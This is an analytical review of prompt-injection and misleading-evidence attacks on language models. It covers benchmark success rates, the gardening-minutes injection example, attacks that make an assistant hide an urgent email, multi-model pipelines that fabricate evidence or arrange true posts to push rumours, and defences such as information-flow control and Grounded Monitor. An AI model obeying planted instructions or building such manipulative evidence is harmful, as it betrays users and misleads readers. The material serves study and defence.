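Newer results suggest that safety training can generalise further than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra refused most of them, even without the filters that protect the public version. It also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, against unfamiliar attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. A model passes that test only if it gives no unsafe help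 in any of the attacker's attempts. However, OpenAI built both the model and the attackers, so these results are weaker evidence of what a determined outsider could find.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, a model treats text it is processing as instructions from its user or operator, although whoever wrote the text doesn't have their authority.

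A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. Before each reply, the surrounding software builds this sequence from the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents or tool results. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give the text that follows them, so it has to infer whose instructions take priority. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data separate, so it stores a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command.

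In direct injection, a user tries to override the operator's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which someone else plants instructions in material the model will read later. The paper compares reading untrusted text to running untrusted code.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a gardening club's minutes and enter the next meeting in a calendar. One member has added a line to the minutes asking any AI that reads them to praise his tomatoes.

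1. The software gives the model the operator's instructions and the user's request.
2. The model opens the minutes with a tool, and the software adds their text to the same sequence.
3. The sequence now contains two requests. The user is entitled to make one, but the member has no authority over the assistant.
4. A model that tells them apart summarises the minutes, and might mention the odd line. One that doesn't praises the tomatoes, and the user has no reason to suspect that anybody asked for it.

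When a user asks for a summary of a document, a line injected into that document does not change the request, so it should not change what the assistant sets out to do. The line may still affect the content of the summary, because the document is supposed to inform the answer. Sometimes the assistant should follow instructions in a document. If the user says to follow the steps in a manual, those steps have the user's authority, so a filter that deleted every command would break the task.

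Greshake and colleagues showed that text the user couldn't see on a web page changed how Bing Chat behaved when it read the page open in the user's browser. Attackers can also send instructions by email, hide them in images or trick users into pasting them. These instructions could make an assistant leak private data, recommend fraudulent websites, misreport what documents say or stop being useful. An email assistant could even forward them to other assistants, spreading them like a computer worm. Attackers need little technical skill, and sometimes only have to state a goal and let the model work out the details.

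### Misleading notes that give no orders

Untrusted text can also change a decision without containing any instructions. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked typed decision models, which some agents use for routine choices because these models are fast and cheap. Such a model receives a description of a situation, a set of rules and a list of options, and scores the options in a single pass without writing text. If its confidence is too low, the software can send the case for review.

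The attacker controls one untrusted field, such as a support ticket or a note, and can add text before or after what is already there. The rules, the options and the trusted facts stay the same. The added text casts doubt on those facts or makes claims about the status of the case, so that it competes with the trusted evidence. If y* is the correct option, the model's margin is

M = P(y*) − max over o ≠ y* of P(o).

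Suppose a model gives "block" a probability of 0.70, "allow" 0.20 and "escalate" 0.10, so that M is 0.50. A note that contains no commands, and so passes a filter that looks for them, could shift 0.26 from "block" to "allow". Their probabilities would then be 0.44 and 0.46, and the model would choose "allow".

Wang and colleagues developed their attacks on 50 practice tasks per benchmark, using the model's scores as feedback. They then made one attempt on each new task, without querying the model about it first. Against the model jev-1.14, 71.99% of attempts succeeded on average across four benchmarks, and 57.47% did so with high confidence. The model's average accuracy fell from 92.02% to 20.28%.

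When the researchers replaced the misleading evidence with explicit commands on two of the benchmarks, the attack's success rate fell from 70.5% to 39.0% on one and from 65.1% to 43.1% on the other. But commands sometimes work better. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool outputs, a rival attack built from fixed templates succeeded 95.67% of the time, while the misleading evidence succeeded 87.33% of the time.

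The same attack worked only 4.0% and 2.1% of the time on Qwen-3.8-flash, a text-generating model. Wang and colleagues designed the attack for typed models, so these low rates don't show that text-generating models resist misleading evidence in general. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages, for example, lowered the accuracy of 37 text-generating models on economics problems.

Whether a flipped decision is an error depends on how much trust the note deserves. A reliable colleague's report that a review has taken place would be good evidence, but a note can mislead even if everything in it is true. Wang and colleagues fixed the correct answers in advance from the trusted facts and rules. Three language models then judged that the added text left the correct answer unchanged in about 97% of 400 sampled cases. People might have judged some of these cases differently.

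A flipped decision doesn't always lead to a harmful action. In two complete agents, each tested on 150 tasks, the attack flipped 58.67% and 45.33% of decisions but caused violations in only 24.00% and 17.33% of tasks, because a second model or a later check often stopped the action. Two simple defences also reduced the attack's success rate. Reminding the model to rely on trusted facts cut it from 70.5% to 43.5% on one benchmark and from 65.0% to 27.0% on another. Replacing meaningful option names with neutral labels cut it to 38.0% and 18.5%, respectively.

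### How often does injection succeed?

AgentDojo is a widely used test of agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Each trial pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the score depends on what the agent did, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo to test seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker's goal was fixed in advance, attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time with one attempt and at most 5.9% with three.

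The rates were higher when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task. With three attempts, attacks meant to make the agent do its task incorrectly succeeded 7.5% of the time against Opus 5 and 32.4% against Sol. For harmful goals close to the user's task, the rates were 2.8% and 5.7%. An injected goal that resembles the user's request probably gives a model fewer signs that the text is out of place.

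*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see a model's response and revise their attack. They also knew the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers often don't. To succeed, an attack usually had to keep the model's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Every model failed sometimes. The competition's rates are per attempt, so an attacker who tries many times is more likely to succeed than those rates suggest.

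*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that revised its injections up to 64 times, stopping at the first success. GPT-5.5 looked safest against the fixed injections, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it on nearly two-thirds of tasks.

Laboratories now publish their own results, many of them from tests using attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's system card, and OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a similar test.

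| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | people, adaptive | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | people, adaptive | 8.5% |
| BrowseSafe++ | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | fixed | 2.05% |
| BrowseSafe++ | Claude Sonnet 5 | up to 64 | automated, adaptive | 30.66% |
| BrowseSafe++ | GPT-5.5 | 1 | fixed | 0.49% |
| BrowseSafe++ | GPT-5.5 | up to 64 | automated, adaptive | 65.23% |
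| Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | collected | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | collected | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | collected | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | collected | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, OpenAI's card | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | collected | 8.5% |

Sol's two results differ by seven percentage points, so the attacks or settings must have differed between the two cards. This makes a direct comparison of Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% unreliable.

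Extra attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts were independent, ten would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred 99%. Apparently, almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds after a few attempts.

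An attack's success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In BrowseSafe++, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where it tried to change Sonnet 5's answer, but on only 7.90% of the other tasks, where it tried to make the model change something in an application.

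OpenAI's automated tests give much lower rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts Sol's failure rate at 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. Astra's rate for indirect attacks was 0.21% per query. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so a model may do better on them than on unfamiliar attacks. In another test, OpenAI filled a message board with improper instructions, fixed in advance, and left it where an agent doing a browsing task would find it. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

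A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test its resistance to injection.

### What the defences guarantee

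One response is to train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools and documents has no authority of its own. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts, and its score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its science and maths scores held steady, but its win rate in chat against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much people like its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

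Ranking instructions by source does not guarantee that a model will follow its own rules, because the model still has to recognise where each instruction comes from and apply the ranking. Ranking also offers little protection against misleading evidence, which contains no instruction to rank.

A stricter approach keeps untrusted data from controlling actions at all. Microsoft developed a system of this kind called FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, uses information-flow control to block indirect injection deterministically. In information-flow control, software outside the model labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several pieces takes the lowest level of trust among them:

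trust(f(a, b)) = min(trust(a), trust(b)).

A fixed policy then determines which actions may depend on untrusted data. The gardening club's assistant could summarize the minutes, but it could not send an email if the decision to send it depended on them. The software blocks the email however persuasive the planted line is. This works only if the labels and the policy are correct. It also protects only actions, not answers, so the planted line could still make the summary praise the tomatoes.

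The drawback is that many useful tasks depend on untrusted data. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in an email wants that email to determine the amount and the recipient. The software must block the payment, ask the user, or make an exception that an attacker might exploit. Typed decision models have the same problem. If a decision to allow an action depends on an outsider's note, the label correctly marks the decision as untrusted, but somebody still has to decide what to do with it.

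Operators can also restrict an agent's permissions. An assistant without a tool for sending email can't send any, whatever it reads. Limited permissions reduce the damage from a successful injection but don't prevent one, and they make the agent less useful. They also can't rule out harmful uses of a permission the task requires. The assistant that hid the contract deadline, for example, needed inbox access to do its job.

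Asking the user to approve important actions is a compromise. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though the tests measured unintended actions in general rather than injection. Giving Sol a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced unintended actions from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall at all. Enforcing approval in the surrounding software would be more reliable, because the policy is itself an instruction that the model has to follow. But frequent requests for approval take up the user's time, and people may start clicking "yes" without reading them.

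### A permanent limit or a tolerable risk?

According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that injection may never be fully solved within the model, because current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They take this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They also note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rates were zero.

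Others think developers can make injection rare enough to tolerate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, although OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, puts the attack success rate at about zero when a well-trained model is combined with detectors and further checks on its actions.

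The two views are compatible, since a problem can be impossible to eliminate and still become rare. But seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were 2%. A rate that one user could tolerate may also attract an attacker with many targets. If an injection succeeded against 0.2% of assistants and an attacker sent it to a million of them, about 2,000 would follow it. That might be acceptable if the worst outcome were harmless, but not if each assistant could empty a bank account.

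## Can supplied evidence mislead even when every statement is true?

Unlike prompt injection, misleading evidence contains no instructions for the model. Fact-checking may expose it if it is false, but some attacks use only true statements.

### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much invented evidence can shift a model's belief in false claims. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, then invent evidence for each claim by playing three roles. The planner drafted the evidence, the reviewer flagged anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and the refiner rewrote the flagged items while keeping their misleading point. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

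On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 1.72 with the planner's drafts, so these crude fabrications made it slightly more sceptical. The rating rose to 3.57 after one round of rewriting and to 3.91 after three. A single item from the third round raised GPT-5's rating by 85.4%. This is a relative rise in the score and doesn't mean that GPT-5 became 85% sure of the claim. Because the scale runs from 1 to 5, a move from 1 to 2 is a 100% rise but covers only a quarter of the scale.

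Qwen-Turbo was easier to mislead with its reasoning mode on. After three rounds of rewriting, it rated the hardest claims 4.05 with the mode on and 3.36 with it off. Without evidence, the two ratings were almost the same. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason builds on whatever premises it receives. The fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

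These shifts don't necessarily break a consistency rule, because the fabricated evidence is new information. Human experts found 89.5% of the items they reviewed credible. If the model made a mistake, it was giving too much weight to an unverified source.

As a defence, Wan and colleagues had an analyst model describe the intent behind each item before the target model read it. This lowered the ratings of false claims by between 8.4% and 40.9% on average. To show that intent is recognisable, they had GPT-5 classify the items. GPT-5 identified about 99% as supporting the claim, but honest evidence also supports its claim. The defence still needs a test on true claims with genuine evidence, because a warning that made a model doubt everything would also lower the ratings of false claims.

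### One true sentence

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that adds a single sentence drawn from evidence the model already has. The title refers to attacks that fool an image classifier by changing one pixel.

The attack targets a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 term for the often unstated link that lets evidence support a conclusion. Suppose an abstract reports that patients who took a drug had fewer headaches than patients who took a placebo. The conclusion that the drug works depends on the warrant that such a difference is good evidence of an effect. An undercutter, a term from the philosopher John Pollock, weakens the warrant without denying the evidence or the conclusion. "The trial lasted only four weeks" is an undercutter, whereas "The drug doesn't work" is a rebuttal because it denies the conclusion.

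If the abstract already gives the length of the trial, the added sentence tells a careful reader nothing new. If the evidence E entails the added sentence δ, then E and δ together imply nothing that E doesn't already imply alone. So if the correct answer depends only on what the evidence implies, adding δ can't change it. The resulting invariance rule is that inputs with the same logical consequences should get the same answer. A model that changes its answer when δ is added breaks this rule.

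People sometimes give a wrong answer because they overlooked part of the evidence, and rightly change it when somebody points that part out. Hu and colleagues attacked only answers that matched the benchmark's, so they counted every change as an error.

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed a function that copies the contents of a log into a web page. The function is vulnerable because anyone who can write to the log can insert code that the page will run. Luna correctly called it vulnerable with a confidence of 0.93. After the attack added an analyst's note that one write to memory stays within its allotted space, Luna called the function safe with a confidence of 0.98. The note is true, but it concerns a different kind of flaw. It doesn't really weaken the warrant for the original verdict, so this case looks closer to distraction by irrelevant text than to undercutting.

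### When one sentence is enough

Hu and colleagues use a simple model to work out when weakening one warrant can reverse an answer. Each possible answer has a score, and each warrant adds some amount to each score. The model gives the answer with the highest score. For a wrong answer y and a warrant w, three quantities matter:

- γ is the margin, meaning how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of y.
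- d is how much w contributes to that margin.
- η is the largest share of w's strength that a true sentence can remove.

Removing a share t of the warrant's strength changes the margin from γ to γ − d·t. A reversal is therefore possible exactly when

C = η · d / γ > 1,

where y is the wrong answer for which d/γ is largest. Suppose that a warrant contributes 1.5 to a margin of 0.8 and that a true sentence can remove up to 60% of its strength. Then C = 0.6 × 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.125. At full effect, the sentence takes away 0.9, and the wrong answer leads by 0.1. If the sentence could remove only half of the warrant's strength, C would be about 0.94 and the correct answer would keep a lead of 0.05.

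To reverse an answer by weakening a single warrant, an attacker needs one that contributes a lot to the answer and that true sentences can weaken substantially. An attacker who can weaken several warrants can also combine smaller losses. If an answer leads by a margin of 0.8 and true sentences can reduce the contribution of each of two warrants by 0.5, neither reduction is enough alone, but together they reverse the answer.

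The threshold explains the attack's design but doesn't predict its success, because nobody has measured these quantities in a language model. The threshold model also assumes that a sentence can weaken one warrant without affecting the others. In practice, the attacker, also Luna, lists the warrants in the evidence and picks one that seems decisive and open to qualification. It then writes up to ten sentences qualifying it.

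### How often the attack worked

The researchers tested eighteen models on two tasks. One used 1,000 questions about medical abstracts, which the models answered with "yes", "no" or "maybe". The other used 1,000 computer functions, half of them vulnerable. In the main test, the attacker tried its added sentences on the target model one at a time, never together, and stopped when one worked. Success rates cover only the questions that each model initially answered correctly.

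| Task | Models | One sentence tried | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | proprietary | 18.6% | 37.6% | 57.8% |
| Medical abstracts | open-weight | 25.8% | 48.5% | 66.8% |
| Code | proprietary | 24.1% | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| Code | open-weight | 60.4% | 77.0% | 93.1% |

Averaged over the two tasks, the attack succeeded within ten tries 54.9% of the time against proprietary models and 80.0% against open-weight ones. Most attackers couldn't test ten versions on the system they wanted to fool. When Luna had to choose one sentence without seeing any response, the rates were lower for every model tested both ways. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, they fell from 47.6% to 26.8% on the abstracts and from 42.9% to 20.5% on code.

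The 93.1% for code is less impressive than it looks, because many of the "correct" answers that the attack reversed were probably lucky guesses rather than well-founded beliefs. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the open-weight models averaged only 54.4% before the attack. Qwen2.5-7B called nearly everything safe, recognising 31 of the 500 vulnerable functions, and scored 50.2%.

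The medical results have a different weakness. Any change from the benchmark's answer counts as a success, even one from "yes" to "maybe". Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a true remark about a small sample or a possible confounder is a reason for caution, and the line between "yes" and "maybe" is partly a matter of judgement. A count of changes from "yes" to "no" would be stronger evidence that the attack leads models to false conclusions.

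Comparison with two other kinds of sentence shows how much the choice of warrant and the qualification matter. Luna was both attacker and target on 100 questions from each task, with three tries per question.

| Added sentence | Medical abstracts | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies the decisive warrant | 55% | 37% |
| Qualifies a minor warrant | 27% | 21% |
| Restates a detail neutrally | 11% | 28% |

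On the medical questions, the full attack was five times as successful as a neutral restatement. On code, the difference between 37% and 28% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Just repeating a detail of the function often changed Luna's verdict, so the code results are better evidence that the judge is unstable than that undercutting has an effect.

Training for reasoning didn't reliably make models harder to mislead. On the medical questions, all five reasoning models were easier to mislead than comparable models without that training, by 5.2 to 28.0 percentage points. On code, the two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 models were harder to mislead than the ordinary versions. The models in these pairs differ in more than reasoning, whereas the Qwen-Turbo comparison used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off.

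### Were the sentences true?

The attacker was told to write true sentences, but nothing guaranteed that it did. Hu and colleagues used a model to check each sentence against the original evidence. It found unsupported content in 11.9% of successful medical attacks and 4.2% of successful code attacks. Among the sentences chosen without feedback, the figures were 8.4% for medicine and 2.6% for code.

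Leaving out the unsupported sentences changes the results only a little. Luna's own rate of reversed answers falls from 59.6% to 52.5% on the abstracts and from 57.6% to 55.2% on code. However, the checker was also Luna, and it accepted any "reasonable interpretation" of the source, which is a looser standard than the entailment that the invariance rule requires. A sentence that goes slightly beyond the evidence adds information, so a reversed answer is then weaker evidence of inconsistency. People who know medicine or software security could check a sample to estimate how often this happened.

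When asked whether any part of the input looked suspicious, Luna identified the added sentence in only 7.5% of successful medical attacks and 8.8% of successful code attacks. It also flagged something in 25.6% of the unaltered abstracts.

Discussion among several models made errors more common. Luna, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each read the evidence with the added sentence and answered, then saw the others' answers and could revise their own. A majority vote decided the team's answer. The researchers selected 232 teams that were right before the discussion and 232 that were wrong. After the discussion, 55 of the right teams had switched to a wrong answer and 11 of the wrong teams had switched to a right one, so the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%.

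The researchers set the 50% starting rate themselves and used only cases in which the sentence had already fooled Luna, so the result shows the direction of the change but not how often such a team would err in practice. No comparison group of models reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, so the discussion itself may not have caused the extra errors. The researchers also told the models not to assume an attack.

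### True reports in a misleading arrangement

True statements can undercut a conclusion that the evidence supports, and they can also suggest an unsupported one. For instance, one set of posts during the 2014 siege at a Sydney café said that hostages were visible through the windows and that someone had counted 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts never said that everyone counted was a hostage.

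In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) call this failure narrative overfitting. The model infers a connection between true fragments, then treats it as if the fragments had established it. They compare this to the Kuleshov effect in film, in which viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the shots around it.

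Their attack, Generative Montage, uses GPT-4.1-mini in three roles:

1. A writer selects true reports about an event and combines them into a story that makes a chosen rumour plausible without stating it as fact.
2. An editor splits the story into short posts and orders them, placing related details next to each other and leaving clarifications until later.
3. A director checks the posts against the source reports, scores how strongly they suggest the rumour, and sends weak versions back for revision.

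The posts then appear in a simulated social media feed under several names, as if independent people had written them.

The researchers tested fourteen models on 1,090 rumours from six news events, mostly crises such as the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Each model first summarised the feed without knowing the rumour and then judged whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 42.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%.

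The feeds clearly influenced these judgements. When three models judged 158 of the rumours from general knowledge, without a feed, they called between 6% and 20% of them true. After reading the feeds, they called between 57% and 89% of them true.

Newer and larger models sometimes resisted better. Acceptance fell from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the GPT-4.1 family, it fell from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. But among the Qwen2.5 models it rose with size, from 55.4% to 71.9%. The study didn't include the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show whether the improvement across Claude Haiku versions has continued.

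On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the complete procedure reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 69.7% without the editor, 63.5% without the director's feedback, and 26.8% when a single model did everything from one prompt. The order of the posts therefore seems to matter less than repeated selection and revision. However, this comparison covers only one event, and the shorter procedures also used different prompts and fewer calls to the model.

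### Did the models believe something false?

The 1,090 targets include both claims marked false in the source data and claims marked unverified. A model that accepts an unverified claim has gone further than its evidence allows, but the claim may still be true. The acceptance rates therefore measure unsupported conclusions rather than false beliefs.

Some of the feeds also came close to stating the rumour. One target rumour was that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam, and the story behind the posts mentioned reports of a conversion. A reader who says such a feed "supports" the claim may be using the word in its ordinary sense, which doesn't require proof. The models also had to choose between "true" and "false", with no option such as "not established" to distinguish a model that was convinced from one that merely found the rumour more likely than not.

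Confidence scores don't settle this either, because the model rated its confidence in its own summary of the feed before it had seen the rumour. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more.

### Why voting and review didn't help

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a second stage would catch the errors. When five runs voted on each rumour, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. When another model reviewed the feed and the five reports, it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

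Voting removes errors only if they are fairly independent and each voter is right more than half the time. If each of five independent voters accepted a false rumour 70% of the time, the majority would accept it 84% of the time. The observed rates are close to those of single runs, which suggests that the same feeds tended to mislead all five. Their agreement added little evidence because all five received the same posts.

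### Influence and support

An inspector might try to detect a misleading feed by looking for the post that affects the model most. Hu and colleagues tested this by measuring a model's belief as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to "true". They showed each post alone to six open-weight models to find the one that raised each model's belief most. Deleting that post from the full feed lowered the log-odds by an average of 2.73 more than deleting another post at random. A fall of 2.73 would take a belief of 90% down to 37%. The difference ranged from 0.08 for the smallest model to 7.71 for one of the two largest.

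The influential post's effect depended on its surroundings, and inserting it into ordinary reporting about the same event didn't consistently raise belief in the rumour. A post can also be influential without being misleading, since good evidence should influence a reader. In artificial worlds where the researchers knew exactly which conclusions followed, they measured how much the posts in a feed differed in their separate effects on belief. A threshold based on short, plain statements flagged 73% to 100% of the misleading feeds, but it also flagged 81% to 100% of the feeds whose conclusions did follow.

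### A monitor that looks for direct support

Their proposed defence, Grounded Monitor, therefore asks whether any post would establish the claim if it were accurate. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post by its relation to the claim. A post can establish the claim, suggest it without establishing it, count against it, or have no bearing on it. If n_g, n_a and n_u are the numbers of posts that respectively establish, suggest and count against the claim in a feed of n posts, the monitor calculates

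salience = (n_g + n_a − n_u) / ⌈n/2⌉,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. It treats results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The alarm sounds if the salience is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim.

In a set of seven posts, four describe delays and stranded passengers at an airport, one reports a plane landing there, and two are about the weather elsewhere. The salience of the claim that the airport has closed is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and the alarm sounds because none of the posts contains that claim. If an official closure notice replaced one of the four posts about delays, the salience would be the same but the alarm would not sound.

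The alarm sounded for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of the feeds that listed ordinary reports in chronological order. But this mainly shows that the monitor can detect a feed built to promote a claim. When the researchers used the same procedure to promote 80 true claims, the monitor found no direct support in 61% of those feeds. Since these feeds also had high average salience, the alarm would probably have sounded for most of them too.

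The researchers then gave the monitor's warning to four models and added "uncertain" to the possible answers. They tested the models on 158 rumours and the 80 true claims, counting an answer as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a second version, with fictional names and newly written feeds that made the events harder to recognise, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

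Part of this gain may come from greater caution rather than better judgement. The warning told the models to answer "uncertain" when a claim was only suggested, and for a rumour that answer counts as correct. A model that never accepted any claim would score 158/238, or 66.4%. With the fictional names, the warned models scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, so the best beat that baseline by about ten points and the worst by about two. The study also introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together. A group with the option but no warning would show how much the monitor itself contributed.

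The monitor also misses conclusions that depend on more than one post. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart can show that a plane was falling fast, even though neither shows it alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check such chains of evidence.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* has four authors, all of whom also worked on Generative Montage, so the two attacks don't independently confirm each other. The studies by Akimitsu, which used irrelevant passages, and by Wang and colleagues, who wrote misleading notes, partly support the same conclusion, but neither limited the attacker to statements that the evidence already implied.

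Grounded Monitor wouldn't stop the one-sentence attack, because the model abandons the correct answer even though the evidence supports it. For that case, Hu and colleagues propose checking separately whether the new sentence is true and whether it justifies changing the answer. The note about the memory write would pass the first check and fail the second. They have not yet tested this defence, and the second check requires a model to judge how much a true statement matters, which is what the attacked model got wrong.

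## Could an ideal reasoner be manipulated by what it is shown?

A true statement can mislead even a reasoner who makes no mistakes. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna committed a burglary, a 40% chance that Ben did and a 50% chance that Clara did. Anna is guilty. The detective learns, correctly, that Clara was abroad, and Bayes' rule raises Anna's probability to 20% and Ben's to 80%. The detective has ruled out a false possibility but is now less accurate overall, since the sum of the squared errors for the three suspects rises from 1.22 to 1.28. *Decreasing accuracy through learning* suggests that this happens often, though probably not when the remaining possibilities started out equally likely.

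More evidence would normally correct the detective. But an adversary who chooses the evidence could withhold it, or keep adding true evidence that raises and lowers the detective's confidence. Abram Demski, who studies reasoning under logical uncertainty, calls the second tactic trolling. His main result concerns a reasoner that learns from mathematical proofs.

### How a reasoner learns from a proof

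Probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A mathematician who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%.

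To allow for this kind of uncertainty, a reasoner can spread its probability over many combinations of true and false sentences, including some that are impossible for reasons it has not yet discovered. It enforces only the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". It then treats a proof like an observation, removing the combinations that conflict with it and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

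Demski's essay *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes that the reasoner condition on "x is provable" rather than on x itself. A proof from another computer then counts as much as one the reasoner finds itself, provided the reasoner knows that the computer uses the same logic. Demski also wanted the reasoner to change its mind about mathematics only in ways its earlier self would have endorsed.

### The trolling theorem

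The theorem covers any prior, meaning any set of starting probabilities, that meets three conditions:

- A program can compute the probability of every sentence of arithmetic.
- The probabilities obey propositional logic and GLS, a logic of provability in which whatever is provable is true.
- No provable sentence has a probability of zero.

If a reasoner with such a prior makes naturalistic updates on a stream of theorems, a troll who can insert theorems into the stream can make the probability of at least one sentence swing up and down forever, coming as close to 0 and to 1 as the troll likes. This can happen even though every statement in the stream is true. Demski's follow-up, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes this failure to converge as about as bad as it could be.

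In a simpler version of the proof, mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, the reasoner conditions on the theorems themselves. Let x be a sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. A sentence is refutable if its negation is provable.

1. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. This is a standard result in logic.
2. The reasoner can compute P(t | x) for any sentence t, so "Is P(t | x) above ½?" is a test that a program can run. The test must therefore go wrong somewhere. Either some provable sentence scores ½ or less, or some refutable sentence scores more than ½, in which case its negation is provable and scores less than ½. In both cases, there is a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ ½.
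3. Because t is provable, "x implies t" is provable too, and the troll shows the reasoner a proof of it. This removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, but no cases where x is false. The odds of x fall by at least half:

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ · P(x) / P(not x).

4. The same argument applied to "not x" produces a theorem that at least doubles the odds of x.
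5. After each update, the reasoner's probabilities still meet the conditions, so the troll can halve or double the odds again.

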